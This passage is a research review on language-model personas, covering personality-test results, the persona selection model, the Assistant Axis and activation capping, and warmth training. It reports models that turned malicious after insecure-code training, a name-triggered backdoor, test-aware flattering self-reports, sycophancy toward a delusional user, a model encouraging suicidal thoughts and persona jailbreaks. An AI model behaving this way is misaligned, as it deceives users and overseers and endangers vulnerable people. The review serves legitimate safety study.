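Sending messages only after drift gave no consistent advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. Each message applied only to the student's next reply, and its effect seems to have been short-lived. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about five points between ratings with no message in between, and changed by less than one point when there was a message. The five-point drop includes the steep early decline, so it overstates how quickly the effect wore off.

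The way the researchers measured drift may explain part of the 87% reduction. Another model wrote the specific instructions after seeing the student's scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges would rate next. Such instructions could raise the scores without making the student more convincing in other ways. The study also had no real students for comparison. A person with ADHD might show fewer symptoms as a conversation moves on from the school day, so some of the decline could be realistic. However, a fall from 27.5 to 7.6 within 28 turns seems too large to explain this way.

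## Personality questionnaires given to chatbots

Leins and colleagues measured a persona by having judges rate the simulated student's behaviour. A quicker method is to have a model rate itself on a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. Researchers have done this with characters a model plays and with the Assistant.

### How the test works

A personality inventory is a list of short statements, such as "I am the life of the party", and people rate how well each one describes them. Most inventories given to chatbots measure the Big Five traits, which are openness (curiosity and interest in ideas and art), conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), extraversion, agreeableness (being kind and cooperative) and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious or low). The Big Five Inventory, which *AI Psychometrics* uses, has 44 statements rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree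 strongly). Some statements are scored in reverse, so a 2 for "I tend to be quiet" counts as a 4 for extraversion. The score for a trait is the average over its statements.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) reports the average scores of three OpenAI models that took this test 20 times each, alongside averages for people.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
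|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5's conscientiousness is about 1.6 standard deviations above the human average, and its neuroticism is about 1.1 below. On every trait except extraversion, all three models differ from people in the direction most people would consider flattering. *AI Psychometrics* also found "surprisingly homogeneous" profiles among its six English-language models. But some early models, such as GPT-3, often scored high on traits like manipulativeness and narcissism, which *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, attributes to the unfiltered text they learned from. Post-training is therefore a likely source of the more flattering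 profile.

### Seven models and seventy people

Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff compared seven models with 70 people in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. Both groups filled in questionnaires in German and answered open questions about their interests, hopes and behaviour under stress, according to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 and Orca 2 to Gemini 2.5, and each answered ten times. On average, the models' descriptions of themselves showed more conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability than the people's did.

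Each model's profile was fairly stable across attempts. This stability means less than it would for a person, whose mood and circumstances change between tests. A model starts every attempt with the same parameters and questions, so its answers are likely to be similar.

Ten people and six chatbots then judged each writer's personality from the 140 self-descriptions. The human judges scored the models' texts higher than the human texts on every trait, especially emotional stability. This matches the questionnaire results, but the texts were also self-descriptions, so the match shows only that models describe themselves as favourably in prose as on a rating scale. The chatbots rated the human writers' openness and self-esteem higher than the human judges did, but this difference doesn't show which group was right.

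The human judges correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a text 83% of the time, compared with 67% for the chatbots and 50% for guessing. The best two chatbots, Gemma and Gemini, did about as well as the average person. Both the human judges and the chatbots mistook AI texts for human ones more often than the reverse. The human judges said they relied on the length of the AI texts and their stilted, technical wording.

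### Whether the scores are consistent

Because a test can produce a number without measuring anything, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, put 18 models through the checks that psychologists use on new tests for people. Each prompt contained one statement, a rating scale, a short description of a person, such as someone who likes to remodel homes, and an instruction to "respond in a way that matches this description". The researchers recorded the option on the scale that the model gave the highest probability, rather than having it write an answer. Combining 50 descriptions with five introductions and five versions of the scale gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

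One check was reliability, or whether answers to statements about the same trait go together. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of statements, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to statement $i$, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the total score. Suppose there are two statements, and the answers to each have a variance of 1. If respondents always give both the same rating, the total has a variance of 4 and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0. If they move in opposite directions, alpha is negative.

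The base model PaLM 62B had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67, depending on the trait. A negative value could arise if a model picks high numbers under some prompts and low numbers under others, whatever the statement. Under the high-number prompts, it would tend to agree with both "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet", and reverse scoring would turn these similar answers into opposite scores. The post-trained version, Flan-PaLM 62B, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s.

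The researchers also gave every simulated respondent two inventories, one with 300 statements and one with 44. If both measure extraversion, a respondent who scores high on extraversion in one should score high on it in the other. The two extraversion scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for other traits, and the researchers wanted this difference to average at least 0.40.

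| Model | Correlation, same trait on both tests | Margin over other traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, base | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B, post-trained | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B, post-trained | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, post-trained | 0.80 | 0.40 |
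| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

All six base models failed. Of the twelve post-trained models, five reached the margin of 0.40, and Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o did best overall. Even GPT-4o did not separate the traits well, since its correlation of 0.90 and margin of 0.48 imply an average correlation of 0.42 between different traits. That could happen if the model made some of its simulated people more admirable overall than others.

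The correlations here come from differences between prompts, most obviously the 50 descriptions, rather than from differences between people, as in a human study. The results therefore show that a good model plays each character consistently across hundreds of separate questions, but not that the Assistant has a personality that the test can measure. The base models' failure may reflect the format more than an inability to represent a person. Kang and colleagues found that base models continued real people's conversations more convincingly than assistants did, in a task that didn't involve rating statements from 1 to 5.

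### Setting a trait and reading the results

Serapio-García and colleagues then tried to change the scores. They collected 104 adjectives associated with the traits, such as "silent" and "talkative", and added words like "a bit" or "extremely" to define nine levels of each trait. Moving one trait from the lowest level to the highest raised Flan-PaLM 540B's median score by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4. The score of the post-trained version of Mistral 7B moved by only 0.78. Setting all five traits at once was harder for every model. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set that trait alone, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five.

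An adjective in a prompt could easily affect a rating of a similar adjective, so the researchers also examined social media posts that four models wrote as the same simulated people. A separate program estimated personality from the posts, and its estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. When Flan-PaLM 540B simulated extremely neurotic people, its most frequent words included "depressed", "stressed" and "nervous".

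So the traits also appeared outside the questionnaire. But the same prompt produced both the scores and the posts, and a model can write "nervous" after reading "extremely anxious" without having a stable character. The comparison with people also favors the models, because the prompts gave many of the simulated people extreme traits that are rare in real samples, and extreme cases tend to raise a correlation.

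In *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and Cao, 2023), models with assigned personalities wrote stories, and human readers identified some of the personality traits with up to 80% accuracy. Their accuracy dropped significantly when they knew that an AI had written the stories.

### Different scores in different languages

In October 2026, several news outlets reported that chatbots have different personalities in different languages. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China published the underlying study in *Royal Society Open Science*. They gave a 60-statement inventory to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Mandarin. Le Chat also took it in French. Each chatbot took each of its versions 30 times, with instructions to answer as itself.

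According to RedUSERS's *Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and Le Chat scored higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness in English than in Mandarin, while Gemini scored higher on conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism in Mandarin. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* reports that GPT-4o scored 4.74 for openness in English and 4.03 in Mandarin, while DeepSeek scored 4.38 in English and 4.81 in Mandarin.

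Translation alone doesn't explain these figures. If the Mandarin statements were simply harder to agree with, every model's score should fall. Instead GPT-4o fell by 0.71 points and DeepSeek rose by 0.43. The difference between those changes is 1.14 points, and an effect of translation that is the same for both models would cancel out of it. (The models could still interpret a particular translated statement differently.)

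GPT-4o and DeepSeek ended up further apart on openness in Mandarin than in English, which also counts against a simple cultural explanation. If Mandarin made every model answer like a typical Chinese person, the two should have moved towards the same profile. The researchers also found that the models' profiles did not match those of people in their developers' countries, and the Chinese models differed greatly from the Chinese population.

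The remaining possible explanation is that each model learned to present itself differently in each language. A developer's post-training data may contain more examples of a polished assistant in one language than in another. This would fit the results for GPT-4o, Le Chat and DeepSeek, which seemed more open in the main language of their developer's market or in English, but not those for Gemini. The study didn't test this explanation.

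Other experiments show that an implied nationality can change scores even when the language stays the same, so translation can't explain the change. UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used* describes research in which ChatGPT's scores also changed when it conversed with English speakers from different countries, in line with stereotypes about those countries.

To separate the two influences, researchers need to vary language and nationality independently. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) did this with 8,000 respondents simulated by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, each playing an American or a Korean and answering in English or Korean. GPT-4 reproduced the known differences between the two countries on all five traits, though its ratings were too high on average and varied less than real people's. But those respondents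 were assigned a nationality, while the five chatbots in the 2026 study answered as themselves.

Scores can also depend on settings that have nothing to do with the user. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) tested six models and found that neuroticism and extraversion scores changed with the sampling temperature, which controls how often a program picks less probable tokens. The study of three OpenAI models found that temperature affected the spread of scores but hardly changed their averages.

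### Self-description and behaviour

People's answers to personality questionnaires help predict their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether this is also true of language models. It compared models' self-reported traits with their behaviour in tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The self-reported traits did not reliably predict behaviour, and where the two were related, the relationship often differed from the one found in people. Giving a model a persona changed its self-reports as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour.

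This doesn't necessarily contradict the social media result, because a post about one's own day is close to a self-description. A model can write nervous posts without changing how much risk it takes in a gambling task. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap in simulated shoppers, who denied knowing a product but rated it differently from an invented one.

An assigned trait does affect some behaviour. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, reports that agreeableness was the main trait that made the three OpenAI models more cooperative, while other traits had limited effects. But cooperativeness is part of what "agreeable" means, and "cooperative" is one of the adjectives Serapio-García and colleagues used to raise agreeableness, so telling a model to be agreeable may be much the same as telling it to cooperate. A stronger test would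 be whether the trait changes behaviour that its description doesn't mention.

Models may also describe themselves more favourably because they are taking a test. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI’s social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* describes a study in which GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM-2 seemed to detect that they were being tested and then gave more flattering answers about themselves. The bias was stronger in newer and larger models. This makes the rise in conscientiousness from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and others like it, hard to interpret, since the newer model could be more careful in its work or just better at giving the expected answer. Presenting one statement at a time, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, removes the clues in earlier statements, but each prompt still looks like part of a questionnaire.

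Some critics doubt that human personality is the right concept for models at all. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, found that models' answers did not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality. In a later paper, *Personality Without Persons?*, the same team asks whether the inventories describe models appropriately, whether they capture differences between models, and whether the answers reflect the same underlying factors as in people. A test could fail on all three counts even if its scores were very repeatable.

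Defenders of the method accept part of this criticism. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* reports that the researchers who studied 18 models warn against "blindly trusting survey instruments" that psychologists developed for people. In St John’s College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García argues that their method can be used to check whether a test predicts behaviour, and that rules for AI are pointless if nobody knows what they are measuring. On this view, poor predictions are a reason to reject a particular test for a particular model, but not to give up on measurement.

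That reply is reasonable, but the checks so far mostly concern characters described in a prompt. A chatbot answering as itself gives nearly the same answers every time, so there is almost no variation to compare with its behaviour. Researchers would need to compare many chatbots and see, for example, whether those that call themselves more honest mislead users less. They can also measure a persona from a model's activations, which doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

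## The default assistant character and what shifts it

When a chatbot fills in a questionnaire as itself, it answers as a character, the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model learns to write as a huge range of characters because its training text is full of real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and the chatbot's behaviour depends largely on that character's traits.

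Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and do not claim that the idea is original. They credit Andreas, a pseudonymous writer called janus (2022), and Shanahan and colleagues (2023), among others. Shanahan and colleagues argued that role-play is a useful way to understand chatbots. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) summarises this earlier picture as a model averaging over many possible characters, and adds that some of these characters are more likely than others.

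### Training examples as evidence about a character

The account predicts that training the Assistant on an answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. For instance, researchers trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who hides flaws in another person's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training data fit a malicious character better than a helpful one.

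Models trained on insecure code do not become broadly malicious when the training prompts openly ask for it. Copying can't easily explain this, since the answers are the same whether or not the prompts ask for insecure code. An explanation based on character can, because writing bad code on request is just following instructions. Marks and colleagues also cite work on GPT-4o that found a feature controlling this kind of misbehaviour. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that training had strengthened a type of character the model had already learned.

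Some of Marks and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". They think this happens because the Assistant draws on human characters, but articles on the subject often use the same phrases, so the model could have reproduced them. Reproduced phrasing explains less well why a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a blazer and a red tie.

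### Bird names from 1838

Harmless training data can also shift the character. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for the name of a bird with one of 208 outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Afterwards the model wrote as if it were living in the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, it might state that the United States has 38 states.

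An example with invented numbers shows how a few bird names could have such a wide effect. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is a 19th-century character start at one to a million, and that such a character is 20 times as likely as a modern one to answer with an obsolete name. Five such answers multiply the odds by $20^5$, or 3.2 million, making the 19th-century character about three times as likely as the modern one. Marks and colleagues discuss this view of training as updating on evidence, but consider it somewhat too strong given what researchers have observed.

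The calculation also leaves out a modern assistant who uses old names only when someone asks about birds. The training answers fit this character as well as they fit the 19th-century one, so adding more bird names would not favor either. Something else must determine which one a model learns, and the outcome seems to vary between models. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in an open model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B.

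Clarke and colleagues ran their own version with Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b and put the name "Michael" at the start of every request. After training on 600 of these examples, the models showed a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of their replies to Michael on general subjects. They then added 20,000 examples in which users named James or Alice received bird names that are still in use. The rate in replies to Michael rose to 72% for Qwen and 77% for Gemma, while the rate for James and Alice stayed low.

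Clarke and colleagues suggest that this depends on whether the data let a model separate Michael's name from the request for a bird. In the original examples, the two always appear together. The request is more prominent, so the model mostly links the old-fashioned answers to it, and the effect largely disappears when the subject changes. The added examples answer the same request with current bird names, so only Michael's name can explain the difference. General instruction data, which provide no such contrast, had almost no effect.

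Their percentages are probably too high. An AI judge classified the replies, and when a person checked 220 of Gemma's replies that the judge had counted, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona. Much of the rest contained historical or archaic fragments but no consistent speaker. A model that uses old phrases here and there may have picked up a style without adopting a character.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists persona selection as one of three explanations that researchers have offered for such side effects, along with ordinary learning that depends on the details of the data, and the geometry of a model's internal representations. To make better tests possible, Ye and colleagues used an automated search to create 6,575 training sets with unexpected effects. On a sample of 64, machine-learning researchers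 predicted a side effect correctly 63% of the time and a leading language model 86%, where guessing would give 50%. The search favoured data whose effects were hard to foresee, so the researchers' low score isn't strong evidence against the persona account. But if the account is right, people who apply it should be able to make better predictions.

### The Assistant Axis

Researchers can also look for the Assistant in a model's activations, as Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did in *The Assistant Axis* with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and 240 questions whose answers should depend on character, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under five different prompts per role, which gave 1,200 answers for each role.

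Lu and colleagues had another model check how well each answer fitted the role. They discarded the answers that didn't fit, and separated those in which the model fully adopted the role from those in which it still called itself an AI. For each role and degree of role-play, they then averaged the activations over all the words of the answers to get one long list of numbers.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which such lists vary most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultant and reviewer. Activations from different models can't be compared number by number, so Lu and colleagues compared the roles' positions along each model's main direction. These positions correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models.

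On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from the consultant end, compared with at least 0.27 from an end on each of the next nine directions. The method didn't force this result, because the analysis had used only the roles. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the default Assistant minus the average for the fully adopted roles. The axis is close to the main direction but easier to calculate reliably for other models.

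The main direction may still reflect more than character. Some of the averages came from answers in which the model mentioned being an AI, so the direction could partly separate those answers from the others. It could also partly capture style, since bards write very differently from consultants.

Steering provides better evidence, because it changed the identity the model gave. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". When steered away from the Assistant end, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. When steered further, it gave its name as C-17 and described praying to "the god of the code". Llama and Gemma also took on other identities more often when steered this way, though Gemma rarely claimed to be human.

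The direction seems to exist in some form before post-training. Lu and colleagues steered base versions of Gemma and Llama along it while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more helping professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings. This supports the claim that the Assistant developed from human characters in the training text. Lu and colleagues also found nearly identical main directions in Gemma's base and post-trained versions, but this result is weaker evidence because the base model was processing answers the post-trained model had written.

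### Conversations that move a model away

To study persona drift, Lu and colleagues tracked each model's position on the axis through simulated conversations. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 played the users, each holding 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near their usual position when they helped with code or writing, but moved far towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness.

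Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept a model near the Assistant end. The model moved away from that end when users shared their distress, pressed it to describe its own experience, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

Lu and colleagues then turned each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used that list to predict the model's position in the next reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position.

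That is plausible, but the two figures don't establish it. A single message usually reveals whether a conversation is about code or grief, and a model's position differs greatly between the two, so recognising the subject could account for much of the first figure. The second is hard to interpret because, even if a model's position depended only on the latest message, the change in position would also depend on the message before it, and would be small as long as the subject stayed the same. Putting the same message at the end of different conversations would be a better test.

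If Lu and colleagues are right, a model that has drifted should return quickly once the subject changes. In one of their examples, Qwen had taken on an assigned role, and a series of practical questions brought it back to its usual range.

The default persona may be less stable during coding than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long sessions in which they worked through a programming job step by step. Some drifted substantially, mostly in their register and identity-related behaviour. In a closer look at when drift began, some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Condensing the record of the session, as coding tools do when it gets too long, did not reliably restore the usual persona. Some of these tests ran for up to 1,500 steps, so they don't contradict Lu and colleagues' finding of little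 drift within 15 turns.

A model that has moved away from the Assistant isn't necessarily harmful. The angel and demon roles are about equally far along the axis, but Qwen gave harmful replies more often after playing a demon than an angel. Across all the roles, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52).

Some of the simulated conversations went badly wrong. In one, a user believed they were discovering AI consciousness, and their family was worried. Qwen told the user that they were "not losing touch with reality", which Lu and colleagues regard as sycophancy. In another, Llama ended up encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts.

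### Keeping activations within a range

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such drift with activation capping, which changes a model's activations only when they fall too far from the Assistant end:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $v$ is the axis (scaled to length 1), $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the model's position on that axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $\tau$ is 10. If the model is at 4, the smaller of 4 − 10 and 0 is −6, and subtracting $-6v$ moves the model up by 6, to 10. If it is at 13, the smaller of 13 − 10 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. Ordinary steering would move the model by the same amount in both cases.

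They set $\tau$ close to the default Assistant's average position and applied the cap at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona to get around its safeguards. Without the cap, 65% to 89% of replies to these prompts were harmful, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly 26% to 35%.

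At the best setting, capping did not clearly reduce scores on Lu and colleagues' tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly raised a few scores. However, they used the same tests to choose among many combinations of layers and thresholds, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new tests. The tests also did not cover fiction or role-play, which capping seems most likely to weaken because both require the model to leave the Assistant's usual range.

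They also replayed the worrying conversations with capping. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised that its user was in distress and suggested contacting other people. The user's messages were unchanged, so these replays don't show how a person would have responded to the more cautious answers.

### What a role keeps of the Assistant

The axis measures how far a role is from the Assistant, but not what the two have in common. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find out. They studied Gemma-3-4B in three settings: as the Assistant, as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), and as a writer of short stories. The 42,500 prompts covered 25 emotions.

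Every role-play prompt began with "You are", so surface wording could easily have produced false results. Danilov and colleagues reworded the prompts. Among the features they measured between the user's turn and the reply, they kept only those that stayed active after the rewording. They also dropped features that were rare or about equally active everywhere, then steered the model with each remaining feature to see its effect.

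At the middle of the three layers examined, the Assistant shared 44 features with the personas and only seven with the stories. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and every persona. Another, for identifying as Google's Gemma model, was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the persona, although personas such as a janitor or a dog are not language models. Both features were almost absent from the stories.

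Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds to it, whereas a story character lacks this core. They found the same overall pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference from stories may be exaggerated, though, because the personas were replying to a user, often an upset one, while the narrator of a story has nobody to comfort. Stories in which one character comforts another would be a fairer comparison.

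Other work gives the Assistant a special place among a model's characters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls it a privileged persona rather than one passing role among many. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* had models play characters, such as a pirate, and judge whether they had written a text. The best predictor of the pirate's judgement was how surprising the text was to the pirate compared with the Assistant, and this held whichever character had written it. A persistent Assistant core could also help explain why GPT-4.1 still laid out a solution step by step when playing a novice chemistry student.

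Danilov and colleagues also identified two features that seem to move Gemma between answering from outside a scene and speaking from within it, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode. One was active in all the stories, in nearly all the samples for the janitor, robot and dog, and in 45% of those for the teacher. It was active in only 4% of the Assistant's samples, but this rose to as much as 23% when the user expressed stress and 16% when they expressed anger. In such cases the Assistant sometimes added stage directions or used theatrical language, much as Lu and colleagues' models became theatrical when steered far from the Assistant.

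In a small test of 12 emotional conversations, Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama took about four turns to reach the level typical of role-play. The simulated users kept the same emotional tone throughout, so Llama's slower rise is some evidence that earlier turns matter as well as the latest message. However, the messages may have become more intense, which would produce the same rise.

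### Whether anything besides the persona has aims

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chatbot does. They describe a range of views, using deliberately informal comparisons. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature, nicknamed a shoggoth, that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals, so any goals would belong to the Assistant.

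On an intermediate view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use, and its choices could serve an aim that no persona has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would mislead users even though neither character lies.

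An experiment with an imaginary coin shows how hard it is to choose between these views. In one version, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a dice problem if the coin came up heads and a seriously harmful request if it came up tails. The text stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words rather than reply as the Assistant. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

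Post-training therefore changed more than the Assistant's own turns. Perhaps the network has taken on the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view suggests. Or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into text by other speakers, which is compatible with the operating-system view. The model could also have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues do not think such results strongly favour any of these views.

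Their account can also accommodate a lot of evidence that seems to contradict it. Models sometimes state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a strange mistake for a character who is good at mathematics. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is trying to portray the Assistant but lacks the ability to do it well. This explanation is reasonable for an arithmetic mistake, but if any behaviour that seems unlike a person's can count as a poor portrayal, such behaviour can't be used to test the account.

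If all of a chatbot's aims belong to the Assistant, developers can focus their safety work on giving that character good intentions. Marks and colleagues think much larger amounts of post-training could create aims outside any persona. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but their impression was that personas remained just as good a guide to behaviour.

### How far character training reaches

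Even if only the Assistant has aims, it may be hard to change them across all of a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text to give the Assistant better role models. They cite a study by Tice and colleagues in which the finished assistant behaved better when the early training data contained more descriptions of well-behaved AI, and worse when it contained more descriptions of badly behaved AI.

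OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Researchers trained a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI, and it behaved worse in situations like those in the documents. But the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning, and it didn't carry over to more realistic tests of the model as a chatbot and agent. On those tests, training on documents about well-behaved AI led to about the same scores as training on documents about badly behaved AI. OpenAI describes these results, which come from a single model, as early.

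Knowing beforehand how far the effects of a given kind of training will extend would help developers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment as one reason to study how Anthropic's models work internally.

OpenAI's result seems to be the opposite of the bird-name result, in which training on a narrow set of answers changed GPT-4.1's behaviour on many subjects. Clarke and colleagues' experiments suggest how both could happen. A model can link what it learns to its character or to a particular type of request, and only a change in character should affect its behaviour everywhere. Qwen hardly changed on other subjects when it was trained only on Michael's requests for birds. Character training that covers too few kinds of situation might likewise change little in other situations, although Clarke and colleagues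 did not test character training.

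## How adaptation and warmth affect users' trust

Many developers want the Assistant to sound warm or to suit each user's tastes. People may trust such a chatbot more, whether or not it deserves their trust, and the change in manner could also make its answers worse.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how warmth affects accuracy. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

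The models answered 1,625 questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest on medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on general knowledge (4.9 points). For example, most models will say it is a myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. A warm model might call coughing "an interesting response", according to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026).

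Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence to each question. In this sentence, the user expressed a feeling, a false belief or both, such as feeling down and thinking that the Earth is flat.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
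| An emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions is lower. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The effect of sadness resembles Lu and colleagues' finding that distressed users move a model away from its default persona, though the cause may differ.

In the analysis of false beliefs, warm models made 6.8 points more errors on plain questions, and adding a false belief widened the gap by only about four points. Warm models were more sycophantic, but most of their extra errors on questions with a false belief would probably have occurred without it.

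### Whether warmth caused the errors

Further training can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors to 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in the prompt instead of training for it also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

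In their most important check, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. After this "cold" training, error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They ran this check on two models in the first version of the study and added GPT-4o in the version published in *Nature*. The title's claim about warmth training also became more cautious, changing from "makes them less reliable" to "can reduce accuracy".

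Given the cold models' results, the conversations themselves are unlikely to have caused the damage. But the warm style included validating language as well as friendly words. Validating what someone says is close to agreeing with it, so the training may have taught some of the sycophancy directly.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the root cause. They trained three models on about 15,900 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm versions. On tests of general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine, the models trained on the original replies lost an average of 6.3 points and those trained on warm replies lost 5.9 (calculated from the published scores). They attribute the losses to the mismatch between the long chats used in training and the short factual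 questions used in the tests.

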